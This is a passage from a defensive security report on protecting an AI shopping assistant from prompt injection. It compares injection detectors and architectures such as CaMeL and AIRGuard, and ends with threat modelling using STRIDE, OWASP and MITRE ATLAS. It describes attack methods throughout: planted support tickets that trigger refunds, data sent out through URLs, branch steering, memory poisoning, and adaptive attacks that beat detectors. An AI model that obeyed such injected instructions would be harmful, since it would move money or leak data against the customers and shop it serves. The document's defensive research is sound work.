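PIDS-Bench also includes 405 attacks disguised with look-alike characters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. The three trained detectors caught between 96.5% and 98.8% of them. These detectors had been trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a new one. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 32%, but it also caught only 37% of the attacks in the benchmark's main test, so the disguises were not its main problem.

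Detectors made different kinds of errors on different unfamiliar subjects. One of the trained detectors caught only 43.5% of attacks that used programming vocabulary. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though this share varied widely between training runs.

Formatting can cause false alarms too. Many tools return JSON, a format that puts a label before each value. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless security-related prompts in JSON, their best detector flagged 72% of them, compared with 38% of the full unwrapped set. Liu found that removing the labels from AgentDojo results cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its detection rate almost unchanged.

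Sheltron accepts a metadata field for the source of a text. When Liu set this field to "tool result" instead of "other", the share of harmless τ-bench results that Sheltron flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A developer could therefore make the detector unusable by leaving the field at a general value. As with role labels, the shop's server should set this field.

### Estimating when a verdict is wrong

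A company may be unable to measure its guardrail's accuracy on real traffic, because privacy rules can prevent staff from reading customers' messages and a commercial guardrail may return a verdict but no score. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a second model to estimate whether such a verdict is right. The second model receives the text and the verdict. It learns from public datasets with known answers, then assesses messages that staff aren't allowed to read.

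The researchers used three open guardrails as stand-ins for closed ones. They tested on 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time as Fomin did. Their most accurate second model was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples.

| Guardrail | Verdicts that were right | Best accuracy of GPT-5.4 in assessing them |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

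A company that assumed every verdict was right would also get the score in the middle column. Safeguard scored 69% here but matched every label in the set of permission scenarios, so its score depends heavily on the test.

GPT-5.4 returned only "right" or "wrong". Smaller models gave probabilities, which a company could use to accept the most reliable verdicts and send the rest to a stronger check. If the company tolerated errors in 10% of the accepted verdicts, it could accept between 24% and 36% of all verdicts from the best of these models. At 15%, it could accept between 37.5% and 52%, which would still leave roughly half or more for the stronger check.

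The probabilities were unreliable. Even in the best case, a model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using CorrectGuard to rank verdicts, but not to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. They also tested a version for when even software isn't allowed to read the message, in which the second model receives only a scrambled numerical fingerprint. At a 10% error rate, this version could accept less than 2% of the verdicts from two of the three guardrails.

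A guardrail's verdict is either "attack" or "harmless", so deciding that the verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite one. CorrectGuard is therefore a second guardrail that uses the first one's answer as a hint. Like any model that reads the attacker's text, it is vulnerable to injection.

A simpler way to combine two models is to use a fast detector for the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a slower model. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Prompt Guard 2 as the detector and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. Prompt Guard 2 was often confident when it was wrong, giving the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1%. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send about 92% of inputs to GPT-5.5, and it still blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs.

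These figures are unusually bad for two reasons. First, 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, and Liu found that Prompt Guard 2 does poorly on BIPIA. Second, to avoid missing attacks, Lan and colleagues had set GPT-5.5's threshold so low that it blocked nearly every harmless text in an earlier calibration test. The experiment still shows that a detector's uncertainty poorly predicts its mistakes on unfamiliar attacks.

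Newer models can do much better on direct attacks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability instead of written text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, three of the larger ones caught 96% to 99% of attacks people had written for an online game. The test had only 150 harmless messages, so a 1% rate means just one or two false positives. The test also did not include tool results.

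### Keeping a detector without relying on it

Small detectors are fast. In tests by Lan and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 took about 44 milliseconds per text, while GPT-5.5 took 3.9 seconds, including network delays. At those speeds, checking 20 results one after another would take less than a second with Prompt Guard 2 and 78 seconds with GPT-5.5. The shop can add a small detector without changing the assistant's model or its tools.

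Detectors can also stop common attacks. Most injections on the public web are simple. The AgentDojo attacks are explicit too, and the best detectors caught most of them with few false alarms.

An alert is useful even after the detector has blocked the attack. Staff can use it to find the account that filed the ticket, then search the archive for other tickets from the same person. A sudden rise in alerts may be the first sign of a campaign. Without a detector, the shop might learn of an attack only when refunds went missing.

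However, these detection rates come from attacks that were not adapted to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the fifteen-detector study as upper limits. The false-positive rates are unaffected, because they come from harmless text.

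An attacker who cannot study the detector can still try repeatedly. Suppose a detector catches 82.2% of injections, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, and an attacker files five injected tickets with different wording. If each ticket's chance of being caught is independent of the others, at least one gets through about 62% of the time. The model may still ignore the injection, but then the detector is not what prevented the harm.

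False alarms also take up staff time. In the example of 10,000 results, the detector raises about 209 alerts. If each takes five minutes to review, staff spend more than 17 hours finding nine or ten real attacks. Staff who see 21 false alarms for every real attack may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

The shop can reduce this disruption by choosing a milder response than stopping the task. An honest customer would hardly notice if the application left out one flagged ticket and answered from the others. This doesn't work when the flagged result is the customer's own order record, because the assistant cannot handle the refund without it. A member of staff could then take over.

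Before choosing a detector, the shop can repeat Liu's replay with its own tools, in a test copy of its systems containing only staff-written text. About 3,000 harmless results without a false alarm would give reasonable confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Real tickets would make the test more realistic, but some might already contain planted instructions, so a person would have to read every ticket the detector flagged. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the shop has no sample of the attacks that people will write to target it.

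## What limits the damage when a filter misses an injection?

A detector will miss some injections, and the model will follow some of those. The damage then depends on what the model can do. Some defences are therefore designed to limit the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

These restrictions make an agent less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes designs by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. The shop can accept this limit more easily than most because its assistant has a narrow job.

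### Fewer powers, fixed destinations and confirmation

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the access it needs for its task. If the shop's refund tool accepted any amount and any bank account, one successful injection could send a large sum to the attacker. The shop could instead limit the tool's input to an order number. The tool would then check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, take the amount from the order record and refund the original card. A planted ticket might still trigger a wrongful refund, but the money would go to the customer rather than the attacker.

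A hostile customer could still profit from a refund on their own order, so the shop also needs to limit refunds. If the payment system allows at most 20 automatic refunds a day of up to £30 each, the loss cannot exceed £600 a day, whatever the model does.

The shop can restrict where data goes in the same way. The attack on Grok sent out the user's data by opening a web address that contained the data. The shop's assistant only needs to reply to the signed-in customer, so it needs no tool for opening web addresses or emailing strangers. The chat page should not load pictures linked in a reply either, because requesting a picture could also send data out.

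For consequential actions, the shop can ask a person to confirm. Asking the customer whether they requested a refund would expose one triggered by a planted ticket. Staff have to approve large refunds, because the customer cannot confirm that the shop owes them money. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who constantly have to approve actions may start saying yes to everything. The shop should therefore require confirmation only for payments above the limit, not for every lookup.

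A general-purpose assistant needs different permissions for different requests. Progent, a system from 2025, sets them automatically. According to *CapLite* (2026), it generates a policy from the user's request, checks each tool call against that policy, and updates the policy after every successful call. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared Progent with its own defence on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks with either defence, but 20 more of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent than against the other defence.

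### Separating the planner from the reader

A model that both reads the tickets and chooses the actions can misuse its powers, even if it has few. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and controls the tools. A *quarantined* model processes untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading them.

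This design has a gap, which Willison illustrates with a request to send Bob a document. Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined model return a different address, so that the assistant sends the document to the wrong person.

Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. An interpreter then executes the program and attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments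 and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

### A refund under CaMeL

Suppose a signed-in customer reports a broken kettle and asks for a refund. The privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, but no tickets. It might write the following plan, which the interpreter would check against policies the shop wrote.

| Step in the plan | Source label on the result | Policy before the step runs |
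|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the customer's kettle order | Order record | The account number must come from the login token |
| 2. Search old tickets about this kettle | Tickets, written by other customers | None, because a search changes nothing |
| 3. Ask the quarantined model whether the tickets report the same fault, yes or no | Tickets | None, because this model has no tools |
| 4. Refund the order | Payment system | The order number, amount and card must come from the order record |
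| 5. Reply to the customer | None | The customer must be permitted to read everything in the reply |

If step 2 returns the planted ticket, which contains an instruction to refund £300 to another account, the privileged model never receives the ticket and so cannot add that payment to the plan. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it can only answer yes or no. If the privileged model had written a worse plan that took the refund amount from the tickets, the amount would carry the tickets' label and the policy in step 4 would deny the call.

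In step 5, the policy would use the label for permitted readers to block a reply that quoted an old ticket, because old tickets contain other customers' personal details. The yes-or-no answer inherits the same restriction, so the assistant couldn't mention it unless the shop made an exception. Someone has to write and maintain all these rules, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden.

CaMeL protects an honest customer from the planted ticket, but it assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. It therefore doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer, whose false claim would produce the same plan as a true one. Step 4 also needs a rule about who is entitled to a refund, which the shop can check against its own records, as LEANGUARD does.

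### CaMeL's results and costs

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable, according to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In later tests, it was again secure but lost more task performance. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to their own test system, and their version may not have performed as well as CaMeL can.

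CaMeL's effect on task success also depends on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the planner writes code to process results that it never receives.

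They also divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. An average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Almost all the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were against GPT-5.5. AgentDojo's standard attacks are therefore a weak test of what CaMeL adds to a current model. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that the planner never reads the injected text, so the protection does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

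CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences.

### Ways around a fixed plan

A plan can contain choices that untrusted text may decide. If the shop's plan issued a refund only when step 3 returned "yes", the planted ticket could cause the refund. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their agent operated a web browser, and its plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices. An advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to click it, which opened the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to verify each click, but some attacks got past each check. The shop can avoid the problem by letting tickets affect only the wording of the reply and not the decision to issue a refund.

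CaMeL's labels can miss this kind of influence. Suppose a plan sets "inspection needed" to "no", then changes it to "yes" if any ticket mentions misuse. An injection could make the quarantined model report that none does. The line that changes the value would never run, so the value would keep its trusted label even though untrusted text had determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby and colleagues with finding this weakness and acknowledge that their own extension of CaMeL inherits it. Garby and colleagues also found that when CaMeL automatically retries after a policy failure, the failure can leak information about the data.

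Another gap appears when agents delegate work. Suppose the shop's assistant includes a summary of the tickets in its request to a separate refund agent. The refund agent treats the whole request as its user's words, so it trusts an instruction that came from a ticket. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An instruction hidden in a database of job applicants caused the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

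The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents in separate fields and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped the remaining attacks in the paper's benchmark. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL also checks one call at a time while the plan runs, so it may do most of the work before reaching a forbidden step. It also can't naturally express rules such as "the assistant must eventually close every ticket it opens". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible steps, and a standard verification program searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the search finds such a path, the planner receives it as feedback and can write a new plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some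 safe plans.

### AIRGuard: information without authority

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent read the tickets while it decides what to do, but checks every action before it takes effect. It separates sources of information from sources of authority, so the agent can learn from a ticket that several kettles have the same fault, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise a refund.

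For a proposed refund, AIRGuard would record the type of action, the target order, the expected effect (£30 leaves the shop's account), and the text that most directly led to the proposal. It then looks for a grant of authority that covers the action. A grant specifies who issued it, who may use it, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. AIRGuard rejects any grant issued by a web page or a tool result. The authority for a single step can be narrower than the authority for the whole task, but never wider.

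If a grant covers the refund and the risk is low, the refund goes ahead. Otherwise, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect the action more closely, run it in isolation or block it. A risk estimate can make AIRGuard handle an action more strictly, but it cannot authorise an action that no grant covers. AIRGuard also keeps a history, so it can catch a harmful sequence of ordinary steps, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside server.

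AIRGuard was tested on two benchmarks. DTAP-150 has 50 harmless tasks and 100 attacks in areas such as finance and law. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-ons and helper files. Each cell below gives the rate without a defence, then with AIRGuard.

| Model | DTAP-150: attacks that succeeded | DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed | AgentTrap: attacks that succeeded | AgentTrap: harmless tasks completed |
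|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |

Qin and colleagues emphasise that Haiku completed more harmless DTAP-150 tasks with AIRGuard than with two other defences, ARGUS (52%) and MELON (42%). But AIRGuard still stopped Haiku from completing nine of the 47 tasks it could do undefended.

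Putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini only from 22% to 17% on DTAP-150, while the full system reduced it to 4%. The prompt alone did not reduce the number of harmless tasks completed.

Seventeen attacks on the two GPT models in AgentTrap still succeeded despite AIRGuard. In 11 of them, AIRGuard failed to identify the decisive action as risky. It also cannot stop actions it never receives, such as those carried out inside a tool's own server. For the shop, much depends on how narrowly the grants are written. A grant to "handle refunds" would cover the payment requested in a planted ticket, but a grant to refund one particular order up to its price would not cover any other payment.

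### Guardrails that look for the cause

Causal guardrails estimate which text led the model to propose a tool call. MindGuard does this for tool descriptions by measuring attention. Another method removes each piece of text in turn and measures how much less the model then favours the call. This gives each source a support score *s*, and the guardrail computes

margin = *s*(user's request) − *s*(external text).

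A low margin means that external text contributed more than the user did, which the guardrail treats as a sign of attack.

But ordinary tasks also depend on external text. If a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, the assistant has to look it up. The order record then strongly influences what the assistant does, even though the customer authorised the refund. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They built 24 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same authorised action, but in one the user supplied a necessary value, such as an account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplied it.

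All 24 actions looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool. With Llama as the scoring model, the user's support fell by 0.43 on average and the tool's rose by 0.75, so the margin between them fell by 1.18. Replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one, such as a payment to a different person, lowered the margin by only a further 0.53. A second scoring model, Gemma, gave similar results. The margin contains information about attacks, but a harmless lookup lowered it more than a violation did.

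No threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. When the researchers set it so that no authorised action raised an alarm, the guardrail caught 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. They had to reconstruct this scoring method from its published description, so the original software might perform differently.

They also tested two complete guardrails. One of them, AgentWatcher, adds a language model that reasons about the influential text. When that text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised or not. A planted ticket could therefore make AgentWatcher block a refund that the customer had requested. In a separate test, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but task success also fell from 60%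 to 28%.

AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make the same call if external text had less control over the agent. If the call matches exactly, AttriGuard allows it without further review. This let through 57.5% of unauthorised calls and 29.2% of authorised ones. The later review was stricter with unauthorised calls, but a smaller share of them reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

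The damage also depends on what happens after a block, because the agent usually keeps working. Ahad and colleagues ran the AttriGuard guardrail on 14 complete tasks in which external text contradicted the user. The unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases. After it blocked an authorised call, the agent did not recover in any of nine cases. In the version they tested, some blocks also caused AttriGuard to skip its normal check on the agent's next calls. Tests of such a guardrail should therefore cover whole tasks, including what the agent does after a block.

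The shop could use a low margin as a reason to look up whether the refund is authorised, but should not block a refund on that evidence alone.

### Four hard cases

Each design has different weaknesses. The entries below follow mostly from how the designs work, because no experiment has compared all of them on all four cases.

| Hard case | Least privilege | CaMeL | AIRGuard | Causal guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
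| The task requires following instructions in a document | Works if the permissions cover the steps | Fails if the planner did not foresee the steps | Works if the user's authority covers the steps | May mistake the steps for an attack |
| A permitted call contains a harmful value | Stops it only if the tool restricts that value | Stops it only if a policy restricts the value's source | Stops it if the target is outside the grant | May flag it, but may flag honest values too |
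| An injection distorts a summary | Does not stop it | Labels the summary as untrusted but does not correct it | Stops it only if a step on the way lacks authority | Misses it if no tool call is involved |
| Injected text enters memory and acts later | Limits what the later action can do | Needs the source label to survive in memory | Must recognise that the stored text has no authority | May trace the action to memory, but honest notes have influence too |

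*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. A fixed plan therefore loses little on that benchmark. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks all require replanning and include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely on these tasks. Two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, were so bad at telling helpful instructions from attacks that agents using them completed almost nothing. Progent also struggled, because it is hard to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools.

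A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing many branches. The plans in the study by Foerster and colleagues averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. Their system solved 57% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence when given five attempts per task, and 28% when given one. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that planning is especially hard on the web, because a click has no fixed meaning and many buttons appear only after earlier clicks.

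Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to follow the return instructions in a courier's email. The plan could let the assistant choose, based on the email, among a few steps the shop has approved, such as printing a label or booking a collection. A person would handle anything else.

**A permitted call can carry a harmful value.** Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice on which an attacker has put their own account number. The user wants the agent to pay it, so a plan that reads the invoice and sends the money is correct. CaMeL can stop the payment with a policy that rejects account numbers from invoices, but that policy would also reject legitimate invoices. Without such a policy, CaMeL would allow the payment to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues each tested CaMeL without any policies, so their results do not show how well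 it handles harmful values.

SPA, a planning system like CaMeL, applies a general rule that untrusted data may not control a sensitive action. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with the rule on, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. The shop's refunds avoid this trade-off because the order record already has the correct card. The shop has no such record when it pays a new supplier, so someone should confirm the account number by calling a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

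An injection may do harm by distorting a summary, without any suspicious tool call. A planted ticket could make the assistant tell staff that a dangerous kettle has had no complaints. CaMeL's quarantined model would write that false summary, and the plan would display it like any other.

In a similar test from AIRGuard, untrusted documents were meant to make the agent present a biased ranking of suppliers as authoritative. With MELON, the agent read all eight files and produced the ranking. AIRGuard prevented this only by blocking the agent from opening the list of suppliers. It then let the agent read the other seven files. AIRGuard detected nothing false in the documents, and the same block could have stopped an honest ranking.

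The shop can calculate important facts without a language model, for example by counting the tickets in each fault category. It can also link every summary to the original tickets and require staff to read them before deciding whether a product is safe.

An assistant that keeps notes can carry an injection from one session into another. A planted ticket might lead it to save a note saying that refunds for this kettle need no check. Weeks later, the assistant could read the note as its own memory. By then the ticket would no longer be in the prompt for a filter to examine.

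*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark of 339 such attacks. In one example, a project note says that release reports need a diagnostic section, and a later settings file defines that section as text copied from private notes. Neither file looks dangerous alone. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with several defences and measured how many attack steps succeeded.

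| Defence | Attack steps that succeeded | False positives on clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL, adapted for this test | 74.3% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 13.0% |

In the researchers' preliminary tests, GPT-5.4 with no added defence resisted every AgentDojo attack, so resisting single-session attacks does not show that a model will resist attacks through memory. Their own defence, DASGuard, looks for instructions in any text the agent is about to save, traces where they came from, and removes those without a trusted source. When the researchers removed DASGuard's source labels, attack success rose to 92.7%. The false-positive rates come from only 92 clean steps, and they did not test attackers who knew how DASGuard works.

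SPA also keeps labels across sessions. Suppose the user retrieves the altered invoice on Monday and asks the agent to pay it on Tuesday. On Tuesday, SPA shows the planner that a saved invoice exists but not its contents. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number still has its untrusted label from Monday, so SPA rejects the payment. In tests with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. The rule against untrusted data again sharply lowered the share of harmless tasks completed, from 62.5% to 35.3%.

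The label has to be stored outside the note, where the model cannot rewrite it, because models often drop such warnings when they shorten text. The shop could avoid most of the risk by letting the assistant remember only a few fixed facts about each customer, such as their preferred language. If the shop keeps free-text notes, it should record which ticket each came from, so that staff who delete a planted ticket can also delete the notes the assistant made from it.

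## How does a threat model list the attack surfaces and record what remains?

Every defence for the shop's assistant leaves some attack open, and these gaps are spread across many fields, texts and tools. A threat model puts them in one list so that somebody can decide which to close. People usually build the list by tracing how data moves through the system.

### From data flows to a list

The shop starts with a data-flow diagram. It shows the people and companies outside the system (customers, the courier and the payment company), the shop's programs, and its data stores, which include the ticket archive, order records, past conversations and logs. Arrows show where data moves between them. Configuration needs arrows too, because whoever edits a guardrail's settings or the list of tools can change a decision without sending a message.

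Next, the shop marks the trust boundaries. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) identifies eight in a healthcare assistant and treats every flow across one as a possible route of attack. It groups the threats into three families: ordinary attacks on the platform, such as stolen passwords; attacks on the model itself; and manipulated prompts or context.

For each field or text that crosses a boundary, the shop then asks who can write it and which decision depends on it. The shop has to trace the content back to its original writer, so the writers of the payment company's status message include the customer who typed the reason for return. If no decision depends on a field, the shop can stop accepting it. If only the shop's server can write it, the shop should record that as an assumption and test it. Anything that an outsider can influence and that a decision depends on gets a row in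 the threat model.

It also matters when the system decided to grant access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a support agent that sorts tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up and never checks it again. An attacker who takes over that component can rely on the old "allow" decisions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The diagram would show the connection but not the age of the permission, so the shop has to record that separately.

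Each row then needs to list a control, a test that could show the control failing, an owner and the residual gap. The test matters because a control can be enabled without working, like the two LiteLLM guardrails that never scanned ordinary chat requests. The owner should be someone with the power to change the control.

### STRIDE and its blind spot

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in the late 1990s as a checklist of six kinds of threat. An analyst asks whether each kind could occur at each part of the diagram.

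| Category | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A program sends a false User-Agent header and gets the checks meant for another client |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A customer forges an earlier turn in which the assistant approved the refund |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action afterwards | The log names only the assistant, so nobody can show whose message led to a refund |
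| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A reply includes the injection detector's score, which helps an attacker adjust the next attempt |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Very long messages overload a guardrail that fails closed, so it blocks everyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A planted ticket triggers a refund that its writer could not order |

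An analyst using this checklist can easily miss the planted ticket. Its writer used the form as the shop intended, and nobody altered the ticket afterwards, so the analyst will find no tampering in the archive. The harm begins when the model treats the ticket as an instruction, a step that the diagram shows only as an arrow labelled "old tickets".

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat-modelling methods on one system. One method listed no prompt injection, while the other two found it in four parts of the system. The methods gave limited support for modelling threats from agents' behaviour, exposed system prompts and unsafe use of a model's output. The method with the broadest coverage had its own software and special notation for AI components.

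STRIDE's categories can also be too broad. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of software that runs agents, splits tampering in two because an attacker's data can cross one boundary where the software builds the prompt and another where it starts tools. If the software runs a forged tool call from the conversation history without calling the model, a detector on the prompt would not stop it.

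Some adaptations give STRIDE's categories new meanings. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering means poisoning data or a model to change the model's behaviour permanently, and spoofing means imitating a trusted model service to collect users' prompts. A team that used only these definitions could overlook a planted ticket, which doesn't permanently change the model, and a customer posing as staff, who doesn't imitate a model service. *STRIDE-AI*'s own test of a chatbot did, however, include ten injections in retrieved documents.

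The shop can keep STRIDE and ask one more question about every text the model reads: what could happen if the model obeyed it? For an old ticket, the answer depends on the assistant's tools, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which STRIDE category the attack belongs to.

### STRIDE in *LLM in the Middle*

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, then applies STRIDE to four scenarios: developing a chatbot's model, running a chatbot on the user's device, calling a cloud model from an application, and giving a user an agent. It lists each threat with one or more STRIDE categories, a description, a severity score out of 10, and possible defences from a list of 47. It also gives the matching OWASP risk where there is one.

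In the agent scenario, an attacker emails hidden instructions that lead the agent to run harmful code. This threat is marked with four STRIDE letters, for tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Many other threats also have several letters, so the letters describe a threat's possible effects rather than sorting threats into separate groups.

The email attack scores 7.1. In the cloud scenario, a malicious web page that changes the model's behaviour scores 5.9 and does not count as elevation of privilege. Both are indirect injections, but in the email attack the attacker gets code to run. The score also depends on deployment, so impersonating a user scores 6.4 in the cloud but 5.0 on a device, where the attacker needs physical access. Moia and colleagues note that the scoring method cannot show that insiders are a bigger threat when an outside company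 runs the servers.

To defend against the email attack, Moia and colleagues suggest isolating the code, restricting its permissions, and checking and cleaning the input in several ways. Their tables have no columns for an owner, a test or a residual gap, since those depend on the particular system. The shop can use the rows as a starting list and add those columns itself. Moia and colleagues conclude that there is no "silver bullet" against all attacks, or even against a whole class of them, and recommend several layers of defence.

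### What the public lists add

The shop can find rows missing from its threat model by checking it against OWASP's two lists. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the list for LLM applications covers models used as components of an application, while the list for agentic applications covers models that act, with tools and memory. The shop's assistant answers questions and issues refunds, so the shop needs both lists.

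The 2026 LLM list widens an older entry on leaked system prompts into "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool schemas and retrieved policy text. It tells developers to assume users can discover all of this. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, hidden context should never be the only control on what someone may do. A refund limit that exists only in the system prompt would break that rule.

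The order of the list is a poor guide to the shop's priorities. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although the entry now covers more, including programs that automatically fetch resources linked in a model's answer. The ranking is based three quarters on a vote and one quarter on data about public incidents. Misinformation came seventh because voters placed it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident data.

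*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents. It also covers the risk that a polished explanation will persuade someone to approve a harmful action. The shop therefore adds a row to its threat model for the page where staff approve large refunds.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques, with case studies and countermeasures. It is more useful for designing tests than for finding assets. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques such as discovering an agent's tool definitions and sending data out through a tool call. An attacker could use these one after the other, so the shop should test the combination as well as each step. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques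 and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Users can filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones.

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and access, which helps identify who can write what. The types of access include query access and resource control, as well as control of training data and control of the model, which a list of live requests would miss. If the shop later trained a model on old tickets, anyone who can submit a ticket would gain some control over the training data. NIST also notes that an agent's output returns to the model as input, so a bad answer can affect the next step. The taxonomy lists some attacks more than once because they can serve different goals.

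The shop has to look in its own code and the vendor's manual to find which fields its gateway reads, because none of these catalogues can list them.

### The shop's threat table

An *accepted* gap is one where the shop knows the possible damage and has agreed to bear it. An *unmeasured* gap is a known route of attack whose size nobody has established. The limits in the table come from the earlier example, which allowed at most 20 automatic refunds a day, each up to £30.

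| Surface, and who can influence it | Decision that depends on it | Control | Test | Owner | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail settings in the request: customers | Which checks run | The server discards them and uses the policy for its key | Ask for no checks and send a banned word | Gateway administrator | Unmeasured: fields that the gateway reads but nobody has tested |
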